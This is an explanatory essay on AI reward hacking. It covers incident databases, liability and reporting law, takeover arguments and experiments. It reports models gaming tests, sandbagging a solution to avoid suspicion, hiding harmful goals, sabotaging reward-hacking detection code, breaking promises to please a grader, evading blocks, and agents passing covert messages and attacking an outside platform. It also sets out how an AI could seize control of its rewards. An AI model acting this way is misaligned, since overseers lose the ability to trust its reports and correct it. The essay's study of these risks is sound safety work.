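Another set of labels, from researchers at MIT, comes closer to identifying reward hacking. In March 2025 the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page listed 270 incidents under the largest category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". One of its subcategories covers AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, and the definition mentions reward hacking as a possible cause. But the subcategory also includes deception and power-seeking, so it can't be used to count reward hacks.

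The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news reports. It separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. In a typical entry, *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), AI wrote both the summary and the reason for calling the event a hazard, and a disclaimer states that the information should not be reported as the OECD's official view. The monitor has categories for details such as the industry and the type of harm, but none for what a system was trained to maximise.

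Other projects sort incidents by the damage done. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores severity from 1 to 5 across ten types of harm, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counts 214 incidents already labeled under a separate harm classification. These scores and labels could help someone find deaths, but not work out why the software behaved as it did.

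Labels based on news reports may also understate the role of training. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analysed 499 public incidents and attributed most of them to how people used the system. Some of those attributions are surely right, but if training had taught a chatbot to agree with a desperate user, a news story would show only that the user asked for something dangerous and got it. OpenAI attributes Adam Raine's death to misuse.

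### Deaths that only statistics could reveal

Better databases would not help much in detecting a small increase in risk across many users. Suppose an app raises its users' risk of suicide by 10 percent, from 9 to 9.9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to follow about 18 million users and 18 million otherwise similar people for a year. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do this by giving large groups different versions of the app and matching its accounts to death records. Outside researchers couldn't run this study because they don't have the account data or know who got which version.

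Even a perfect study of this kind would not show which deaths the app caused. Of every 11 users who died by suicide, about one would have died because of the app. Each family could show only a 9 percent chance that the app was responsible, so on the statistics alone all 11 claims would fail a more-likely-than-not test, including the valid one.

The hurried delivery van was different because hurrying multiplied deaths by ten, so it probably caused any given death. Statistics alone can show that a product probably caused a death only if the product more than doubles the risk, and some US courts have used that threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals. For smaller effects, a family needs evidence about the particular person, such as a transcript.

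### Laws written for catastrophes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only when the model is giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder.

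Because the threshold applies to a "single incident", reward hacking caused by one fault in training could kill more people than the threshold number without any incident reaching it. If a flattering chatbot contributed to 70 suicides in different cities over a year, for example, those would probably count as 70 incidents with one death each.

SB 53 also has a separate category, the critical safety incident, which developers must report to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The category includes:

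- death or injury from someone stealing or altering a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- death or injury from loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The deception category doesn't require an injury. A California State Assembly analysis notes that amendments narrowed some of the other categories to incidents that cause harm. A developer may therefore have to report a model that deceived its monitors without hurting anyone, but not a chatbot whose advice contributed to a death.

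New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version set its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definitions but shortens the usual deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. The 72 hours can start once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

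Neither law would help the public much in counting deaths. Both exempt incident reports from public records requests, and the states will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Whistleblowers might reveal more. CalMatters (2025) reports that SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may be among the few people who know what a model was rewarded for.

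### Which rules a single death triggers

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold, counting any death to which an AI system directly or indirectly leads as a "serious incident". Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, will have to report a death within ten days of becoming aware of it. This duty was due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. A separate reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models began in August 2025. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed also sets a ten-day limit for reporting deaths under that duty.

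OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a voluntary process the company added in September 2026. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and anyone who is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases take longer. One of the first six reports described a model that made up earnings data it could not find, and another described models that tried to hide mistakes during training. This is the only one of these rules designed to disclose such behaviour before it hurts anyone, but OpenAI decides which cases qualify.

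Suppose a 16-year-old dies by suicide in early December 2026 after a chatbot running on a frontier model urged him to hide his plans from his parents. A week later, the developer's staff learn of the death and conclude that training on user approval probably taught the chatbot to do this.

| Rule | Does this death require a report? |
|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | No, because the threshold is more than 50 people |
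| SB 53, critical safety incident | Only if the chatbot's behaviour counts as "loss of control" |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force; the same question would arise in 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, because the duty is postponed and would not normally cover an ordinary chatbot |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Probably, within ten days, if he died in the EU |
| OpenAI's framework | Perhaps, if OpenAI made the model and treats the behaviour as misalignment |

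SB 53 does not define loss of control. The family could argue that a model acting against its developer's written rules is out of control. The developer would probably reply that it could have changed or withdrawn the model at any time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation" and "loss of control" as separate risks, which suggests the company would put this case under manipulation.

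The example also makes reporting look easier than it is, because the staff know about the death and have already connected it to training. A developer would usually learn of a user's death only if the family told it, and the deadlines don't start until then.

Older safety rules do better because they require a report after a single death, however little computing power went into the software. In the United States, insulin pump makers must report deaths that their devices may have caused, and robotaxi companies must report fatal crashes. The companies don't have to explain what the software was trained to maximise, but investigators can use the reports to identify which deaths to examine.

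### How families can sue

A family can sue whether or not anyone filed a report. Most US lawsuits over such deaths claim negligence or a design defect. To prove negligence, the family has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. For a design defect, the family has to show that the product was unreasonably dangerous, which is possible even if the company was careful.

Either claim also requires proof of causation. In California, the conduct or design must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, which normally rules out harm that would have happened anyway. Causation is harder to prove in suicide cases, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. Exceptions include cases where the defendant had a special duty to protect the person.

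The first important ruling on a chatbot was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let most of her claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

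The ruling assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the app caused her son's death. It doesn't bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. But the distinction between design and ideas gives families a reason to focus on training. Engineers choose to reward user approval, so that reward is easier to call a design decision than a sentence the chatbot wrote. Lawyers in the first social media trial also built their case on design features instead of posts.

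California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, gives people injured by a violation another way to sue. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users to crisis services. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is software. Injured people can claim their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An early version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other methods of increasing engagement, but legislators removed this. The law regulates how chatbots behave but does not stop companies from training them for approval.

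### Does a family have to prove what the system was trained to maximise?

A family can win a design-defect case by showing that the product was unreasonably dangerous and that the danger was a cause of the death. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Saying that nobody intended the AI's behaviour does not help a company there. Since January 2026, state law has barred defendants from using the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

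Evidence about training could still decide a case. In a negligence claim, it could show what the company knew and when. Internal tests might reveal that engineers had a safer reward and rejected it because users came back less often. Many courts also expect plaintiffs to identify a reasonable alternative design. The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI restored after its sycophantic update might qualify, unless it had a milder form of the same fault.

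Companies control most of this evidence. US plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that they need it, and those in the UnitedHealth case only partly succeeded.

The EU is about to make this easier for claimants. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that whatever it presumes is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is this difficult. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

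A company also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member countries can restrict this defence. A developer might try it for a fault as rare as the delivery van's. It would be weaker for a well-known kind of failure like sycophancy, even if the company had not found it in its own model.

These rules help claimants, but they don't help anyone count deaths from reward hacking. A company that keeps its training records secret could lose because of a legal presumption without anyone learning what behaviour it had rewarded in training. A verdict against a company is therefore weak evidence that reward hacking killed someone, and a verdict in its favour might mean only that the family could not prove causation.

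Some newer lawsuits include claims that don't involve individual deaths. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states suing OpenAI also cite agents that acted against their users' intentions, and that Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies can't reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent the harm. It cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, the threat of damages would be a poor deterrent, because a company can't pay more than it owns. The groups are asking for a court order instead of money.

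## How takeover arguments build on reward hacking

Courts and reporting rules rest on the assumption that after a death people can still investigate the fault, repair it and pay compensation. The best-known arguments that AI could take over start from the same fault, a score that doesn't match what people want, but they describe systems that people may no longer be able to correct. Each argument needs further steps to get from reward hacking, such as a game boat circling in a lagoon for points, to a takeover. Researchers have begun to test some of these steps.

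### Losing control to measurable goals

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human preferences, described two ways AI takeover could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first is slow and does not require any AI system to have plans of its own. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, and badly for goals they can't, such as less actual crime. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so measurable goals would be pursued at the expense of the others. In Christiano's example, law enforcement that aims for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security ends up suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures.

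At first, people notice such problems and improve the measures, as Facebook did when it stopped rewarding angry reactions. Christiano expects fixing the measures to get harder as the systems become more complex, until the fixes also depend on trial and error aimed at some other measurable goal. Meanwhile, people might really be getting richer, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

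The second way is sudden. Training tests many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because people use and trust systems that perform well. The score can't distinguish it from a system that shares its designers' goals. The influence-seeking system would behave well as long as people could replace it. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might set off a chain of failures in automated systems that people depended on, and the influence-seeking systems would no longer have any reason to cooperate.

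Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such systems. He also warned that a society good at fixing small failures might see no medium-sized ones before a disaster. If so, the safety record would look good until the disaster, which makes the argument hard to test.

In both versions, people lose control and can't regain it. Christiano said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that if people delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, the resulting system would be much more powerful than humans. Almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would then be an AI that did not want people to undo the change, he said.

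### Training that rewards fooling the overseer

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) tells a more detailed story about an imaginary company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma trains Alex on a wide range of tasks, with much of the reward coming from human evaluators. Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training eventually produces a model able to do scientific research by itself, and that Magma fixes everyday safety problems but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. The assumptions about racing and precautions are starting points for discussion, not predictions.

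A model that can do AI research has to know a lot about how models learn and about the people who rate them, which Cotra calls "situational awareness". Because evaluators make mistakes, a model will sometimes get more reward for telling them what they already believe than for telling them the truth. If the Catholic Church had trained a model in the 1400s, for example, the model would probably have got more reward by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. A model that is honest only when honesty raises its reward therefore scores higher than one that is always honest. Cotra calls the higher-scoring strategy "playing the training game".

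Reward hacking does limited damage in the laboratory. After release, many copies of Alex do research faster than people can follow, and evaluators have to rely on crude signs such as whether profits are rising. At some point, the copies could get more reward by seizing control of it than by earning it.

A small calculation shows when that would be. Suppose Alex gets 90 percent of the maximum reward under human control. It would get the maximum forever if it took over, and nothing if it tried and failed. With a chance p of success, an attempt pays only if p is greater than 0.9. Now suppose Magma punishes a failed attempt with a negative reward as large as the maximum positive one. An attempt then pays if

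p − (1 − p) > 0.9,

which means p has to be greater than 0.95. The punishment makes attempts rarer, but those that still happen are more likely to succeed. Cotra expects for this reason that punishing early attempts would mostly teach Alex to be patient.

The calculation assumes that Alex is trying to get reward, but training doesn't necessarily produce a system like that. The boat in CoastRunners learned to circle because circling had earned points, and it presumably would have kept circling if OpenAI had stopped counting them. Cotra answers that Alex would probably seek control whatever it wanted, because almost any ambition is easier to pursue without people interfering. But this depends on whether training gives models long-term ambitions at all. Cotra was not confident in the conclusion and called this exact scenario very unlikely.

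### Bad goals from good feedback

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralisation in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. The system's abilities carry over to new situations, but the intended goal does not. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent skilfully ran past it to the right-hand end.

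In 2022, after reviewing the published accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, members of DeepMind's safety team proposed one that combines two causes. The first is specification gaming, in which faulty feedback rewards some bad behaviour during training, and the second is that the system learns goals that turn out to be wrong in new situations. In this account, a capable system would then seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. The team found that five existing accounts, including Cotra's and the sudden version of Christiano's, drew substantially on both causes and would still work with only one of them. If that is right, even a perfect reward would not be enough to prevent a takeover.

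### What each account adds

An ordinary reward hack needs only a flawed score and a system that finds the flaw. Takeover arguments add up to four things.

| Account | Aims that carry across situations | Awareness of being overseen | Ability to act widely | Harm people can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, slow | Not needed | Not needed | Many systems running the economy | People gradually lose the means to correct them |
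| Christiano, sudden | Gaining influence | Needed to look trustworthy | Systems that society depends on | Influence-seeking systems survive the collapse |
| Cotra | Reward, or some other long-term aim | Central to the argument | Many copies doing research | AI controls its own rewards and resists people |
| DeepMind's combined account | A wrong goal, pursued competently | Needed to hide that goal | Enough power to defeat human control | AI keeps the power it has gained |

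Christiano's slow version assumes the least about what goes on inside an AI system, but it assumes a lot about society, since people would have to keep failing to correct the measures for years. The other accounts assume a particular kind of system, so experiments on individual models can provide more evidence about them.

### How much a safe objective has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the argument with a theorem instead of these stories. The theorem covers objectives that depend only on outcomes, such as a reward for curing cancer by any method.

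In this model, a designer has a true reward r\* for every possible outcome but can't write it all down. The designer instead gives the agent a fixed proxy, r̂, before the agent has learned about its environment. The agent then learns all about the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected r̂.

A catastrophe means an average true reward below a safety threshold, V†, which Marklund and colleagues place between two baselines. The higher baseline comes from acting without any knowledge, as when an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower comes from giving a superintelligent robot an arbitrary objective, which it might pursue by rearranging the world into something nobody wants. V̄ and σ̄ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward under the best such arbitrary objective.

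The theorem states that if the agent's performance reaches V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ [1 / supₒ p_att(o)] × D_KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the designer's wishes, so the designer has to communicate at least that many bits. On the right, p_att(o) is the chance that a capable agent could bring about outcome o if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the highest value of p_att(o) across all outcomes. D_KL measures how different two probability distributions are, and Bern(p) is the distribution for a coin that lands heads with probability p. The D_KL term grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary objective get worse.

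The fraction in front accounts for the need for backup plans. If the designer describes only one safe outcome in full, the agent may be unable to bring it about, so the designer has to describe others. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the agent must go through about a million safe outcomes on average before it finds one it can reach. The designer therefore has to specify more when outcomes are harder to attain.

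How alarming the result is depends on the numbers. Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, and no outcome has more than a one in a billion chance of being attainable. The last term is then about 2.3 bits, and the proxy has to contain at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is small compared with the data that AI companies already use. Marklund and colleagues are considering much larger numbers. For a coding agent, one outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of such records.

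### The power grid

Marklund and colleagues apply the model to a utility company whose coding agent maintains the software that runs a power grid. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when sensor readings cross a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes improve the agent's score but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

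An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do this, because it would struggle to make even one change that the company accepted. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the catastrophe results from the agent's competence. Pan and colleagues found something similar on a small scale in a traffic simulation, where only the larger networks learned to block the ramp.

But this contrast depends on random behaviour being harmless, which isn't true of many systems people already use. A car that steers at random at 45 miles per hour is dangerous, even if a robot that falls over may not be. The software that failed to recognise Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian was dangerous because it wasn't competent enough.

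The grid example also falls short of a takeover. If the blackout killed people, reward hacking would probably count as the cause under all four questions, but engineers could then restore the safety limits. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch any single failure once it is found, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to find in advance.

A flawed objective can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy containing very little information can improve on doing nothing if the designers limit the agent's capabilities by the right amount. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". In practice, developers can stop training early or penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but both methods also limit how useful the model can become.

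### Where the theorem is open to attack

The least realistic assumption seems to be that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learns how bad a blackout would be in January learns nothing about how bad one would be in February. People and language models generalise much better than that.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the amount of information needed would still be enormous, because similar outcomes are likely to be about equally attainable, so if the agent can't reach one detailed future, it can't reach the others in that group either.

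That seems doubtful for broad groups of futures. "The lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" describes a vast number of detailed futures, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. If the agent could reach such a group 90 percent of the time, the minimum in the earlier calculation would fall from 2.3 billion bits to about 2.6 bits. The theorem would then no longer rule out a short safe objective, though this would not prove that anyone could write one.

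A critic could also object that developers do revise objectives. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic update within days. Marklund and colleagues agree that an agent could do better if it kept learning what people want, by asking them or getting feedback as it worked, but they leave the question of when this would prevent a catastrophe to future research. Christiano and Cotra suggest that correction might stop because people depend too much on the systems or because the systems deceive them. Showing that correction would fail requires separate evidence, because the theorem simply assumes that nobody corrects the objective.

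Another problem is that the theorem's agent maximises its score perfectly, whereas companies usually train a model for a limited time and then release it with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues accept that such a model is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it, though it might behave as if it were. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### When learning to cheat leads to worse

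Researchers have found "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with a code that signals success. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave more in tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, though nobody had trained it to.

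When the researchers asked the model to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, it hid harmful goals behind a friendly answer about half the time, as its private reasoning showed. Rogero notes that further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. This is close to what Cotra feared, because a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was fixed.

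The experiment supports the claim that learning to exploit a score can lead a model to form aims that carry across situations, but the set-up was artificial. The researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks would work. The rates of 12 and 50 percent come from tests of one model that was deliberately exposed to these tricks, so they don't show how often released models behave the same way.

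The cause may also differ from the one in Cotra's story. The wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the model was told in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable, even though it kept cheating. This suggests the model had associated cheating with being a bad actor in general, rather than worked out that sabotage would earn more reward. If so, the link between reward hacking and wider misbehaviour is real, but developers may be able to weaken it without stopping every hack.

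### Models that work for the grader

Cotra's argument requires a model to care about how its overseers will score it, not just to have picked up habits that scored well in the past. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this "reward-seeking" and presents a way to measure it. Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

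Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader, the software that scores answers during training. They wrote thousands of false documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these two preferences swapped. The documents described the leaders' wishes as well as the grader's because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

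Højmark and colleagues tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
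|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The test showed that its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report to regulators, had similar results.

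Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law. When the documents left out the grader and set two of the others against each other, o3's choices changed much less over the run. That makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

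Training a model to cheat also made it more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research trained the model gpt-oss-120b on coding problems until it learned to pass by changing the test files. On short programming tasks, the original model shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, and the model that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents did not mention changing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that.

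These results support two of the steps that takeover arguments add. They suggest that reinforcement learning can make models more attentive to being graded, and that this attentiveness can carry over from one kind of task to another. Further evidence comes from an Anthropic report, cited by Højmark and colleagues, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

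But a model that follows the grader isn't necessarily planning to seize control of it. The late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a reward-seeking model with a good grader could behave quite well. The danger comes when the grader is wrong or absent, or when the model becomes able to interfere with it. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish models that pursue reward for its own sake from those that pursue it for another purpose, such as avoiding being changed. The two kinds might behave very differently once nobody could grade them.

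The evidence is also narrow. The rise during training comes from one run of one model, and the tasks were mostly short. The researchers had to adjust their documents repeatedly to get reliable results, so finding nothing in a new model could mean either that the model was safe or that the documents had failed. Future models might also detect that someone had implanted the beliefs.

### Agents that go further without going "rogue"

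In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked an outside platform, apparently to cheat on a test. They may still have been pursuing a high score, as their training had taught them to, while ignoring the limits on how to get it. That explanation is simpler than the one implied when people call such agents "rogue", which is that they abandoned their task for some purpose of their own. If so, the agents were behaving like the circling boat, but with much greater abilities.

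This should not be very reassuring, because Cotra's Alex isn't rogue in that sense either. It takes over by continuing to do what its training rewarded. The incident shows that a reward hack can now reach people outside the company running the test, even if the agents have no hidden ambition. It does not show that the agents wanted lasting control, or that people could not have stopped them.

Whether current models could go further depends partly on their abilities. In Cotra's story, a model benefits from trying to seize control only once it is likely enough to succeed. A model with limited abilities would therefore have little reason to try, but this protection weakens as models improve.

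## Safeguards and whether they work against both dangers

Developers can also deliberately protect people by changing how a model is trained, or by limiting and checking what it does after deployment. Several of these safeguards would probably prevent deaths from ordinary reward hacking but do little against a system that understands its overseers, and some could make such a system harder to detect.

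### Keeping a model close to where it started

Chatbot developers already use a penalty to limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. In the form that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives, training maximises

average score − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model near familiar kinds of output, where the proxy is most reliable. In the earlier example of the furious email, raising β from 0.1 to 1 would cut flattery after training from 98 to 60 percent. It would hold back useful learning too.

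D_KL is an average, so it can miss rare disasters just as an average score can. When the delivery van starts driving faster, deaths rise from one in 100 million trips to one in 10 million. The penalty would respond to the change in driving, but the extra deaths would add only about 0.00000014 to D_KL.

Laidlaw and colleagues prefer χ² to D_KL as a measure. χ² penalizes a policy much more for doing things the starting policy almost never did. If training turned a one-in-10-million event into a one-in-100 event, D_KL would rise by about 0.1 and χ² by about 1,000. Neither measure helps if the starting model was already dangerous.

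The usual D_KL penalty can also make a model's written reasoning misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to use open models to repeat Anthropic's experiment on learning to cheat. With the penalty, the models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. A plausible explanation is that open talk of cheating differed more from the starting model's normal writing, so it drew a larger penalty than ordinary-looking reasoning followed by a cheat.

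### Training against the worst plausible score

Designers rarely know exactly how their proxy differs from what they want. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, therefore consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation, r, with the proxy under a reference policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible on whichever of those rewards gives it the lowest score. If the van has earned its points by speeding, that will be a reward that punishes speeding heavily.

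Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let g be the policy's gain in proxy score. Liu and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

Suppose a policy gains 1 standard deviation in proxy reward (g = 1) and its χ² divergence from the reference policy is 2. If the correlation r between proxy and true reward is 0.9, the policy's true reward is at least 0.46 standard deviations higher than the reference policy's. If r is 0.4, it could be 0.52 standard deviations lower. A weakly correlated proxy therefore justifies only small departures from the reference policy's behaviour.

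Liu and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations from Pan and colleagues, the tomato-watering gridworld, and a language model task. It did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' method under the worst plausible reward and was competitive under the true one. But there is no principled way to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several for each task and settled on values from 0.3 to 0.9.

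The guarantee also fails if the policy does anything the reference policy never did, because the opponent can then make the reward arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues left runs with such behaviour out of their worst-case scores and reported separately how common it was. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but the deaths may occur in those runs. They found no such behaviour in the pandemic and glucose tasks, though they acknowledge that their detector may have missed rare events. A far more capable system would have many options that no reference policy had tried, so this method offers little protection against a takeover.

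### Tests that are harder to game

Making a test harder to exploit reduces cheating, and Rogero reports general agreement on this. But agents often look for another way to cheat. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get around the block.

OpenAI had a worse version of this problem. According to Rogero, its models exploited an internal software management system for over two months. They first used it to pass messages to each other, and later had administrator control of it. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It removed the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Days later, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system, and shortly afterwards they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

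A better test can also change which cheats remain. Suppose a model tries 100 cheats and the test catches 90. Training discourages those 90 and rewards the 10 that the test missed. The total number of cheats falls, which is good for anyone relying on the software, but the remaining cheats are the hardest to find.

Developers therefore need measurements that don't depend on a human or AI judge noticing a cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in computing tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, but it can only count uses of the exploits it planted.

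Recent results look encouraging. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on tests by the safety company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8 percent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

A low cheating rate in tests could mean that a model has stopped cheating or that it recognises tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark cut this to 7 percent. The same line only cut Fable 5.1's rate from 57 to 53 percent. Some of Fable 5.2's cheats at first looked like grading errors, because the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.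 This was a few days' work that peralice calls very tentative, but it is a reason to doubt that a good test result will carry over to real use.

### Giving permission to cheat

In Anthropic's experiment, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented wider misbehaviour. This technique is called inoculation prompting. When a model passes a coding test by special-casing the answer, the reward reinforces that trick. It also reinforces disobedience if the instructions demanded honest work, but not if they allowed any method.

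Rogero adds that inoculation lets developers keep learning where their tests are weak, because the model has no reason to hide its exploits. But the model still cheats, and a special case in insulin pump software is just as dangerous even if the agent that wrote it has no wider ill intent. Inoculation therefore protects much more against reward hacking leading to takeover than against ordinary deaths.

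Inoculation has gaps even there. Nobody understands well why it works, and Rogero cites a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues on how common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. For example, a user who writes "just get the tests to pass" might unintentionally repeat the permission from training. The wider misbehaviour is also inconsistent to begin with. In the experiment with open models, cheating appeared reliably but severe misbehaviour appeared only in some tests, so a developer who sees none after inoculation can't be sure that inoculation was the reason.

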